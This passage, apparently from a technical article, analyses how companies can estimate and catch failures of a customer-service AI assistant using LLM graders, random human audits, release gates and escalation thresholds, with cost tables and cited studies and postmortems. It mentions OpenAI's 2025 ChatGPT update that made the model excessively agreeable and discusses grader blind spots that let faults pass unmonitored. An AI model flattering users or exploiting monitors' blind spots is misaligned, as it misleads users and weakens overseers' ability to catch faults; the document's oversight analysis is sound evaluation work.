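No statistical correction can recover the true failure rate from a gate that never flags anything. With a flagged share of zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0 − f) / (d − f), where f is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. The result is zero or negative however many failures there are. If the gate's detection rate is also zero, as it may have been here, adding test cases doesn't help, because the chance of passing is 100% for any number of them. The formula can be useful when the gate flags some outputs. For example, if a gate flags 10% of outputs, catches 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, the true failure rate is 50%.

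The percentages may not carry over to other products, because they come from one agent with one client and the counts are small. The program that generated the conversations favoured situations the gate handles badly, so the gate would probably do better with ordinary customers. The count of 23 defects also depends on one analyst's judgement. When two people independently labelled another 80 conversations, one found problems in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8. People miss defects too, so the true number was probably higher than 23.

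### Human review or statistical certification

*Catching One in Five* concludes that graders should supplement human review, as a cheap check for known bugs that return. Feng and colleagues argue that a grader with measured error rates can support a formal guarantee. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the guarantee also starts with human labels. The first step in Feng and colleagues' test would have exposed the fault in the coffee brand's gate before the team relied on it, because people would have labelled some failures and the gate would have caught none of them.

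A new kind of failure is a harder problem for certification. The test assumes that the grader's errors are independent given the true label and that its average detection rate still applies. A fault like the expired refund policy doesn't raise the share flagged, and labels from the old version contain no examples of it.

The company could find the fault by having people label conversations from the new version. If the fault raises the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, people who read 1,000 random conversations will find about ten failures, half of them the new kind. But by Feng and colleagues' condition, those labels would be better evidence of the failure rate than the grader-based test.

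At a failure rate of 0.5%, then, the company should use its grader to find possible failures, which people then confirm. It should estimate the failure rate separately, from randomly chosen conversations that people have read. Certifying releases with a grader is more useful for a product that fails in tens of percent of cases, if the grader is accurate and the team labels new outputs for each version.

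## Backing the grader with sampling and human review

If people review replies before customers see them, they can stop a failure before it does harm, but only if the grader flags it or the random audit picks it. If they review conversations afterwards, the main benefit is finding a new fault early, and even a weak grader can help a lot with that.

### How much people have to read

Suppose people read every flagged conversation and a random share, a, of the passed ones. With N conversations, a failure rate p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the number they read is

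N × [p × d + (1 − p) × f] + a × (number of passed conversations)

The customer-service company's grader catches 80% of failures. With a 1% audit rate, human reviewers would read 400 caught failures, 1,990 false alarms and 976 audited conversations a month. Reading all 3,366 would cost about $13,500.

When failures are rare, the cost of reviewing flagged conversations depends largely on the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% adds 50 conversations to review, or $200, while raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3% adds 995, or $3,980. For half of the flagged conversations to be real failures, the assistant would have to fail in about 2.4% of conversations, nearly five times its actual rate.

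A company that can't review every flagged conversation catches fewer failures than its grader detects. If reviewers have time for only 1,000 of the 2,390 flagged conversations and pick them at random, they will see about 167 failures. The grader still detects 80% of failures, but the grader and reviewers together catch only 33%.

### When replies wait for review

Suppose the assistant answers by email, and the company holds each flagged or audited reply until a person has read it. If reviewers recognise a share h of the failures they read, the number that still reach customers is

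N × p × [1 − h × (d + a × (1 − d))]

The table uses the 80% grader and reviewers who recognise 90% of failures.

| Audit rate | Monthly cost of the audit | Failures the audit stops | Failures that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | 140 |
| 1% | $3,904 | 1 | 139 |
| 10% | $39,044 | 9 | 131 |
| 100% | $390,440 | 90 | 50 |

The audit stops only a fraction a × h of the failures that the grader missed. Improving the grader is far more effective. If its detection rate rose from 80% to 90%, reviewers would stop 45 more failures and read only 50 more conversations.

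Even a second reading of the flagged replies would be better value than a large audit. Of the 140 failures that get through without an audit, the grader flagged 40, but the first reviewer didn't recognise them. Having someone else read the 2,030 flagged replies that the first reviewer approved would cost $8,120 and could stop another 36 failures, at about $226 each, compared with over $4,300 each for the 10% audit. The second reader will probably catch somewhat fewer than 36, because failures that one person overlooks are often hard for others to see too.

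An audit therefore barely changes the detection rate the company needs. With perfect reviewers, a $5,000 budget and a cost of $100 per miss, the grader has to catch 90% of failures without an audit. A 10% audit lowers that to 89%.

### When review comes after delivery

If people read conversations only after the customer has seen the reply, they can still correct individual mistakes, but the larger benefit comes from stopping a fault that would keep producing failures. That benefit depends on how many failures the fault causes before someone sees one.

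Suppose an update introduces a new fault. A person can find one of the resulting failures either because the grader flags it or because the audit picks it after the grader has passed it. If people read all the flags, the chance that they find any given failure is

s = h × [d + a × (1 − d)]

Here d is the grader's detection rate for this particular fault, which may be far from its average across faults. If failures are independent and each has probability s of being found, the fault causes an average of 1/s failures, including the first one found. If it causes k failures a month, the average wait until one is found is 1/(k × s) months.

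The next table assumes a 1% audit and reviewers who recognise every failure. The first fault doubles the company's failure rate, as the expired refund policy did in the earlier example, and the second fault is much rarer.

| Detection rate for the new fault | Average failures until one is found | Average wait at 500 failures a month | Average wait at 20 failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 2 hours | 2 days |
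| 20% | 4.8 | 7 hours | 7 days |
| 5% | 17 | 1 day | 25 days |
| 0 | 100 | 6 days | 5 months |

A grader that catches only 20% of the new failures still flags one for a person after about five. Raising its detection rate to 80% would prevent fewer than four failures per fault. But if the grader catches none, the fault causes about 100 failures before the audit finds one. As at the release gate, having some chance of catching each type of failure matters more than having a high average detection rate.

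These are averages, and luck can make the wait much longer. A fault the grader can't detect has to cause about 300 failures before a 1% audit has a 95% chance of finding it. The averages also apply only if people read each day's sample on the same day. If the company audits once a month, a conversation waits about two weeks on average before anyone reads it. One example may not be enough to reveal the fault, since reviewers already see about 400 ordinary failures a month. If they need three examples to notice a pattern, the average number of failures before they notice triples. The fault then keeps causing failures until someone repairs it.

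The best audit rate depends on how often such faults appear. Suppose the grader can't see one new fault a year, and each continues until the audit finds it. A larger audit costs more every month but reduces the number of failures before discovery. Total cost is lowest when the company spends as much on the audit as it loses to undiscovered faults, which happens at

a = √(C × new faults per month / cost of reading every passed conversation)

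At $100 per missed failure, this gives an audit rate of about 0.46%, or 450 conversations a month, costing $1,800. At $1,000 per miss, the audit grows to about 1,430 conversations a month, costing $5,700. When a miss costs ten times as much, the best audit is only about three times as large. If customers' complaints would reveal the fault anyway, a smaller audit is enough.

### What only a random audit can show

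Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations can count false alarms but not misses. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, relate this to verification bias, which arises in medical testing when only some patients get the definitive test. They warn that people who mostly check answers a model was unsure of will see too few of its confident mistakes.

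A random audit of passed conversations gives an unbiased estimate of the misses, although a small audit gives a very rough one. If reviewers read m passed conversations and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate among passed conversations is below about

3 / m

This is the rule of three again, applied to the passed conversations.

With 1,000 conversations the bound is 0.3%, which still allows about 290 misses a month. The 80% grader misses 100 failures a month, yet an audit of 1,000 has a 36% chance of finding none of them. To show that there are no more than 50 misses a month, the company would have to read about 5,850 passed conversations without finding a failure, which would cost $23,400. It can combine six monthly audits of 1,000 to reach that number, but only if the assistant, the grader and the customers' questions stay much the same throughout.

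If reviewers recognise only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/m to 3.75/m. The bound also depends on choosing the conversations at random. If reviewers picked 1,000 themselves and found no failures, all the other 96,610 could in principle be failures.

### When to ask a person

Instead of sending people every flagged conversation, a company can use the grader's confidence to decide which verdicts need checking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for a language model that can either act on its own decision or escalate it, meaning that it asks a person. If the model is right with probability P, acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × the cost of an error. Escalating costs one review. The model should therefore escalate when

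P < 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)

If a review costs $4 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 96%. This is the same as the earlier rule to flag a conversation if it has at least a 4% chance of being a failure.

The rule needs an accurate P. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the model's confidence moves the threshold by the same amount. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 5 percentage points would act whenever its true chance of being right was at least 91%. Near that point, the company would accept $9 of expected harm to avoid a $4 review.

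To see where models set this threshold by default, the researchers gave eight of them decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. Each prompt included a simple prediction rule and its accuracy. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers fitted a line to the results to find the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

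| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Error cost that would justify this, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The last column is calculated from the formula. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. The prompts didn't mention costs, so no threshold was correct, but a company that let the model choose would be accepting one of these ratios without knowing it. For the customer-service company, an error costs as much as 25 reviews. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

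The researchers then told two models that an error costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 62% of the time without this information, 64% with it, and 79% when it could also reason at length before answering. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76% with the information, and to 87% with more reasoning as well.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, made Qwen3.5-9B almost perfect, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was, and the model had learned to put that number into the formula. When the prompt left the number out, the model made one up, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. Ordinary code can do this arithmetic without mistakes, so it makes more sense to get a confidence score from the grader, check it against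 human labels and apply the threshold in code.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested a system of this kind for content moderation. Most of them work at Zefr, a company that uses human reviewers alongside AI. They trained a small separate model to predict whether a language model's verdict was correct, using the probabilities behind the verdict, the language model's stated confidence, and whether its output flagged the evidence or the policy as unclear. The system escalated verdicts that scored below a threshold. They set the threshold to minimise total cost on labelled examples.

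The best result was for GPT-4o-mini on a set of English texts. Trusting every verdict cost $127. Using the best simple confidence measure to choose which verdicts people should review cost $132, because it sent them 331 verdicts, many of them correct. The trained model sent 148 and cut the cost to $38. It also had the lowest cost for the other six language models tested on those texts.

Results on a set of videos in 12 languages were mixed. The cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $37 with the best simple measure to $22 with the trained model. But for three of the nine language models, the trained model did no better than the best simple measure, and for two it cost more than trusting every verdict. Reviews in this study cost about 64% as much as errors, and roughly one verdict in six was wrong. The customer-service company has much cheaper reviews relative to errors and far fewer failures, so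 these dollar savings are little help in estimating what it would save.

The signals about unclear evidence and policy can also help decide how to follow up on a case. A more experienced reviewer may be able to settle a case with unclear evidence, but if the policy is unclear, someone needs to rewrite it or the same question will keep coming up.

### Spending a fixed review budget

A cost threshold doesn't limit how many conversations people have to read. If the company has a fixed number of reviewers, it needs to rank the conversations and have the reviewers start at the top. The grader should therefore place as many failures as possible among the conversations they have time to read.

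The usual measure of ranking quality is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a grader ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random good output. *Auditing the Judge* proves that, at a fixed failure rate, this score depends on the average share of failures caught across every possible review budget, from zero to 100% of outputs. That average gives budgets of 90% to 100% as much weight as budgets of zero to 10%. But the flagged conversations the company reads make up only about 2.4% of its total, so most of the score comes from budgets it will never use.

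The paper compares two ways to rank a language model's answers to maths problems. One uses the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the answer is right. The other uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. For Qwen2.5 7B on a set of school-level problems, the AUROC was 0.873 for the first method and 0.858 for the probe, a difference that could easily be chance. But when people could review only 5% of the answers, the probe found 40.2% of the errors and the first method found 30.8%. When they could review 20%, there was no longer a clear difference.

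The share of failures caught also determines how many remain among the unread outputs:

failure rate among unread outputs = p × (1 − share of failures caught) / (1 − share of outputs read)

In the Qwen example, 8.1% of answers were wrong. With the probe, 5.1% of the unread answers were wrong, compared with 5.9% with the other method. However, the probe needs labelled training examples, and it became less accurate for every model when the researchers moved it to a different set of problems and changed some technical settings. A company would have to retest it after a similar change.

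The conversations most likely to be failures aren't always the most valuable to read. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should also consider how much harm an error would do, how easily someone could correct it and how long the review takes. They created 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed reviewers to read 144. Nearly all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by this broader value. But ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that a fixed rule could correct from the evidence, while ranking by value selected about 102. After those corrections, 88% of all the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 72% under the value ranking.

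This advantage depends on how the experiment defined success. The researchers inserted the errors and chose the values for severity and ease of correction by hand. Raising the two ratings behind ease of correction by 0.1, on a scale from zero to one, roughly halved the advantage, and raising them by 0.2 removed it. The researchers also gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer, which would be enough to protect the customer if replies wait for review. When they weighted the remaining errors by severity, the broader ranking did worse, because it favoured errors that were easy to fix over serious ones.

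The idea still applies to the company, because C counts only the harm that catching a failure would prevent. Reviewers should rank conversations by the chance of failure multiplied by C. A conversation with a 1% chance of a severe failure that costs $1,300 is worth up to $13 to read. One with a 10% chance of a routine failure that costs $50 is worth up to $5.

### How many human labels a grader can replace

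If a company wants to know how often its assistant fails but doesn't need to find each failure, it can have the grader judge every conversation and people judge a random sample. Kim calls this a two-stage design. Like prediction-powered inference, it uses the labelled sample to correct the grader's verdicts on the rest. Because the sample is random, the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor.

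How many labels this saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the grader's ratings can predict. Suppose a study would need n* human ratings without a grader. However many outputs the grader rates, people still have to rate at least

n* × (1 − R²)

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human ratings without a grader, and R² is 0.70. If the grader rates 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings are enough. Unlimited grader ratings would reduce that only to 60. The study needs a good estimate of R² beforehand, because overestimating it leads to too few human ratings.

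Concentrating human ratings where the grader is less reliable saves somewhat more. For two equal groups of outputs with R² of 0.8 and 0.3, Kim finds the cheapest plan takes 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second. In her examples, such plans save at most about 13% compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, and barely 2% when the grader's reliability differs moderately between groups.

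The customer-service company would save much less labeling than Kim's study. Its grader catches 80% of failures but raises so many false alarms that R² is only about 0.13, so people would still have to label 87% as many conversations as they would without it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a grader agrees with the correct verdict no more often than the model it judges succeeds at its task, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than two labels used without the grader. This limit applies to the company, because its assistant succeeds in 99.5% of conversations and the grader agrees with people on 97.9%. In practice, the grader makes 1,000 human labels worth about 1,150.

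Dorner and colleagues measured the possible gains on a test of general knowledge and a test of chatbot answers. With simple right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was somewhat larger when the grader gave probabilities. The limit doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, since the grader can then be more accurate than the model.

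Some methods of using a grader can require more human labels than using no grader. Choi and colleagues used human labels only to measure the grader's error rates, then corrected its verdicts with the Rogan-Gladen formula. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. Using the grader reduced the number of human labels needed in 6 pairs on the text benchmark and in none on the benchmark with images. The largest reduction came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, where using no grader would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5 were right 84% of the time, but using them took four times as many labels as using no grader.

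Even these figures favor the graders, because they leave out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to measure the error rates. Running the grader also costs money, so it paid for itself only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the six successful pairs. At the company's $4 a label, the grader would have been worthwhile in four of the six.

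Choi and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the number of labels needed without using a grader. They grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, sampled at random from each group and weighted the results by group size. This works even if the stated confidence is too high, as long as the groups differ in accuracy. With 200 labels, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each group received labels in proportion to its size, compared with about 2.8 for plain random sampling. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.6 points, because too few labels went to the large groups.

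As with the release test, fewer false alarms would save the company far more labels than a higher detection rate. With unlimited grader verdicts, a perfect detection rate would raise the saving in Kim's design from 13% to only 20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 64%, even if the grader still missed one failure in five.

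## Comparing the two uses on one example

Take the earlier example of a new version that quotes an expired refund policy in 0.5% of conversations, which adds 500 failures a month, or about 17 a day. The company will accept an expected loss of $5,000 from such a fault. It can rely on a release gate, on human review after release, or on both. The comparison rests on these assumptions, all invented:

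- The fault turns up in test conversations as often as in live ones, and its failures are independent of each other.
- The grader catches 80% of ordinary failures and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations. Its detection rate for the new fault, d, varies.
- Reviewers recognise the fault whenever they read an example of it, and one example is enough to block or withdraw the version. Ordinary failures don't block it.
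- The harm happens when the customer reads the reply, so finding a failure later prevents only the ones that would have followed.
- The $5,000 covers harm from the new fault. The cost of reading, at $4 a conversation, is separate.

### The results

The gate uses 1,000 test conversations, and a fault that slips through lasts a month. By the slip-through formula, the expected loss is

(1 − 0.005d)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 500 × C

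If each missed failure costs $100, the fault costs $50,000 a month, so the gate can let it through at most one time in ten. A detection rate of 0.46 meets that limit.

At $10,000 a miss, the month's misses cost $5 million, so the gate can let the fault through at most one time in a thousand. Even a perfect grader can't meet that limit with 1,000 test conversations, because there is a 0.67% chance that none of them contains the fault, which leaves an expected loss of about $33,000. A grader with a detection rate of 0.9 would meet the budget with 1,532 test conversations, and one with a rate of 0.46 would need 3,000. People read only the flagged conversations, and this review costs about $100 for 1,000 tests and about $300 for 3,000.

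In review after release, people read each day's flagged conversations and 50 random passed ones by the end of the day. This comes to about 130 conversations a day and costs $519 a day, or $15,560 a month. If the grader catches only 20% of the new failures, reviewers have a 97% chance of finding the fault on the first day. If it catches none, they can find the fault only in the random sample, which takes 4.4 days on average and more than 12 days about one time in twenty.

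The fault costs about $1,700 a day if each miss costs $100, and about $167,000 a day if each miss costs $10,000. At the higher cost, no detection rate can keep this arrangement within budget, because the first bad answer would cost $10,000 even if people read every reply the moment the assistant sent it.

With both arrangements, the expected loss is the chance of slipping through the gate multiplied by the loss under review.

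| Arrangement | Loss if d = 0 | Loss if d = 0.2 | Loss if d = 0.9 | Lowest d within budget | Labelled failures to prove it | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, $100 a miss | $50,000 | $18,400 | $550 | 0.46 | 4 | $100 a release |
| Review, $100 a miss | $7,400 | $1,700 | $1,700 | 0.01 | 1 | $519 a day |
| Both, $100 a miss | $7,400 | $630 | $18 | 0.01 | 1 | Both of the above |
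| Gate, $10,000 a miss | $5,000,000 | $1,840,000 | $55,000 | None | None is enough | $100 a release |
| Review, $10,000 a miss | $736,000 | $172,000 | $167,000 | None | None is enough | $519 a day |
| Both, $10,000 a miss | $736,000 | $63,000 | $1,800 | 0.70 | 9 | Both of the above |

The labelled-failure counts assume that the grader catches every one in the test.

At $100 a miss, review has the lower expected loss unless the grader is good, but it can cost more overall because of the reading. If one faulty version appears each month, the gate costs about $5,100 in harm and reading with a grader whose detection rate is 0.46. Review costs about $17,200, nearly all of it for reading.

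### Finding a fault once, or stopping every instance

A grader that catches 20% of the new failures misses all 17 in a day only about 2% of the time, which is enough to reveal a recurring fault. That detection rate is far too low for a company that wants to stop each bad reply, because four out of five would still reach customers.

Suppose the company instead holds every flagged reply until someone has read it, but never repairs the underlying fault. It then needs the detection rates already worked out for the loss budget, which are 0.90 if a miss costs $100 and 0.999 if it costs $10,000. For those rates it needs 29 and 2,995 labelled failures respectively, while review needs only one at $100 a miss.

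Holding replies becomes much more practical if the company also withdraws the version as soon as it finds the fault. If people read held replies immediately, an average of (1 − d)/d bad replies reach customers before the first catch. At $10,000 a miss, a detection rate of 0.67 is enough, and the company can prove it with 8 labelled failures. If people read held replies only at the end of the day, the company needs a rate of 0.97 and 99 labelled failures to prove it.

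None of this helps with failures that have nothing in common. Finding one of them doesn't prevent the next, so the grader has to catch each one separately.

The small counts also apply only to the detection rate for the new fault, so catching four out of four old refund errors proves little about whether the grader would catch an expired policy. A better test would use past faults that were new when they appeared, with grader instructions written before anyone knew about those faults.

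### What a review really costs

The $4 price is realistic for a short support conversation. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, estimate that a trained rater at Salesforce takes 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute support call on eight qualities. At 7 minutes a call, $4 is about $34 an hour. This is only a rough check, because the paper calls its estimate "directional". *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, paid annotators $25 an hour to judge 50 dialogues and 50 single responses in about 10 hours, or about $2.50 an item.

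Other kinds of output cost far less or far more to review. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid $416 for labels on 5,000 TikTok comments, about 8 cents each. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, puts an expert's review of one deliverable at 109 minutes and $86 on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out that the 109 minutes is the time experts spent grading for the benchmark, used as a stand-in for ordinary review time.

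The price of review can determine which arrangement the company can afford, though it doesn't change the detection rate that the loss budget requires. At $86 a review, the daily reading would cost about $335,000 a month, far more than the $50,000 of harm the fault does at $100 a miss. Reviewing the gate's flags would cost about $2,100 a release, so the gate would save more than it costs if more than about one release in 22 had such a fault.

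At 8 cents per conversation, people could read all 100,000 for about $8,300, and the company might not need a grader. But cheap labels can be less reliable. In the TikTok study, an expert who rechecked 120 comments agreed with the majority of the paid annotators on 88% of them.

The company may need neither arrangement if an error costs little more than a review. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, and found that it was only about 1.6 times the cost of a review. At that ratio, a miss would cost the company about $6, and a whole month of the fault would cost about $3,100, which is already within the budget.

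### How long a fault lasts

A fault can go unnoticed for a month, as one did at Anthropic. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, close to the rate in the example. Anthropic began deploying a fix after 30 days. The error might have lasted longer if an unrelated change hadn't made it much more common in the fourth week. Fixes for two other faults from the same period took between 8 and 18 days.

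Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding assistant in spring 2026 that lasted 34, 15 and 4 days before the company reversed or fixed them. OpenAI was faster in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear two days after the update reached everyone, and a full rollback began the next day.

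These cases probably understate how long faults last elsewhere. Both companies publish reports only about faults they find, and both have millions of users who complain. Even so, Anthropic says early complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback.

When each miss costs $100, the company can stay within budget without a gate if it finds missed faults within three days. It needs a gate with a detection rate of 0.17 if finding them takes a week, and 0.68 if it takes three months. When each miss costs $10,000, a gate with 1,000 test conversations can meet the budget only if the company finds missed faults within about four days, and the detection rate must then be 0.98.

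Review after release also requires permission to read users' conversations. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to them, which made its 2025 faults harder to investigate. A company with similar rules might not be able to audit 50 random conversations a day.

### How common the fault is

Moderately rare faults require the highest detection rate from the gate's grader, because common faults are easy to catch in testing and very rare ones do little harm in a month. At $100 a miss, the worst case is a fault in about 0.14% of conversations, which requires a detection rate of 0.74. A grader that reaches 0.74 for every fault keeps the expected loss within $5,000 however common the fault is. Proving that rate takes 10 labelled failures. At $10,000 a miss, the same protection would take about 74,000 test conversations, even with a perfect grader.

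Review after release, by contrast, is too slow for common faults. A fault that affects more than 1.5% of conversations costs over $5,000 on the first day, before the review is finished. A gate would almost certainly catch a fault that common, even with a mediocre grader.

But the gate can catch only the faults that its test conversations trigger. One of the faults in Anthropic's coding assistant appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. If a test set contains no idle sessions, even a perfect grader can't catch that fault at the gate.

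### Blind spots and harm that can be undone

Suppose the grader misses every failure from one in ten new faults and catches 90% of the failures from each of the others. At $100 a miss, the gate's expected loss rises from $550 to about $5,500, just over budget. The expected loss is about $2,200 with review and about $750 with the combination. At $10,000 a miss, the combination's expected loss is about $75,000, almost all of it from the faults the grader can't detect.

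Real graders have blind spots of this kind. Sayyad and colleagues distorted eight recorded calls by clipping their loudest parts. The human raters' average clarity score fell by at least a point on all eight, but the grader's clarity score didn't fall on any. The grader lowered its scores for other qualities on four calls, so someone who read every score might have noticed a problem. With only eight calls tested, the true detection rate could still be as high as 31%. The researchers suggest using simple signal-processing code to detect clipping and send the affected calls to people.

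Adding a second automated check doesn't help if it misses the same failures as the first. Before the 2025 update, OpenAI's behaviour tests generally looked good, and a small number of users liked the new model in a trial. Neither the tests nor the trial was designed to detect excessive agreement. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

If the company could undo half the harm by contacting affected customers, the gate would need a detection rate of only 0.32 at $100 a miss. At $10,000 a miss, review after release would stay within budget only if the company could undo at least 97% of the harm. It would also have to find the affected customers. A text search may be enough if every bad reply quotes the same expired sentence, but otherwise the company again needs a grader that catches nearly every bad reply.

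### Blocking a good version

The gate can also block a version with no new faults. Suppose a reviewer mistakes one flagged conversation in 200 for a new fault. With about 24 flags per release, the gate would wrongly block about 11% of such versions.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how often versions are faulty. If one in 20 has the fault and each miss costs $100, a gate with a grader at 0.46 saves an average of $2,250 a release. The gate is worth having unless a wrongly blocked version costs more than about $20,000 in delay and engineers' time. If the company already reviews conversations after release, though, the gate saves only about $75 a release, which is less than the cost of reading its flags. If each miss costs $10,000, the gate saves about $7,500 a release even with review in place, and it is worth having unless a wrong block costs more than about $69,000.

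OpenAI faced a choice like this in 2025, when an update had good test results but a few testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released the update, later called that the wrong decision, and promised to block releases over such doubts even when test results look good. That policy will also block some good versions, so it makes sense only where a bad release does much more harm than a delay.

### A gate followed by an audited release

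At $10,000 a miss, combining the gate with review is the only one of the three arrangements that can meet the budget. The gate makes the fault less likely to reach customers, and review shortens the time it lasts, so a grader with a detection rate of 0.70 is good enough when the two are used together. The gate also catches common faults before they do harm, while review finds the rare ones that a test set is likely to miss.

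If each missed failure costs $100, reading conversations all month is hard to justify when the only purpose is to find new faults. Reading only for the first day after each release costs $519. With a grader whose detection rate is 0.46, this reduces the expected loss from a faulty version from $5,000 to about $170, so it saves money if more than about one release in nine is faulty. If faults are rarer than that, the gate alone is cheaper, provided the grader has few blind spots.

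If a miss costs $10,000, the company shouldn't let the gate depend on the grader. People could read all 1,000 test conversations for $4,000 a release, and the chance of missing the fault would then be 0.67%, however well the grader detects it. Even if the grader never flagged the fault after release, the daily audit would keep the expected loss at about $4,900. That leaves almost no margin, because the expected loss would be about $8,900 if reviewers recognised only 90% of the examples they read.

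A gradual release provides the margin. Suppose the company gives the new version to a tenth of its customers for 12 days and takes all 50 daily audit conversations from that group. The audit is as likely as before to find the fault on any given day, but the fault does a tenth of the harm until the audit finds it. The expected loss falls to about $700, or $1,400 with the weaker reviewers. Reading the audit conversations for those 12 days costs about $2,800.

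Anthropic has promised similar measures for changes that might make its coding assistant less capable, including a waiting period, broader tests and gradual release. But a small first release isn't enough on its own. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first in 2025, and OpenAI's trial users liked the faulty update. The 12-day trial protects the company only because people read a random sample of what the new version told customers.
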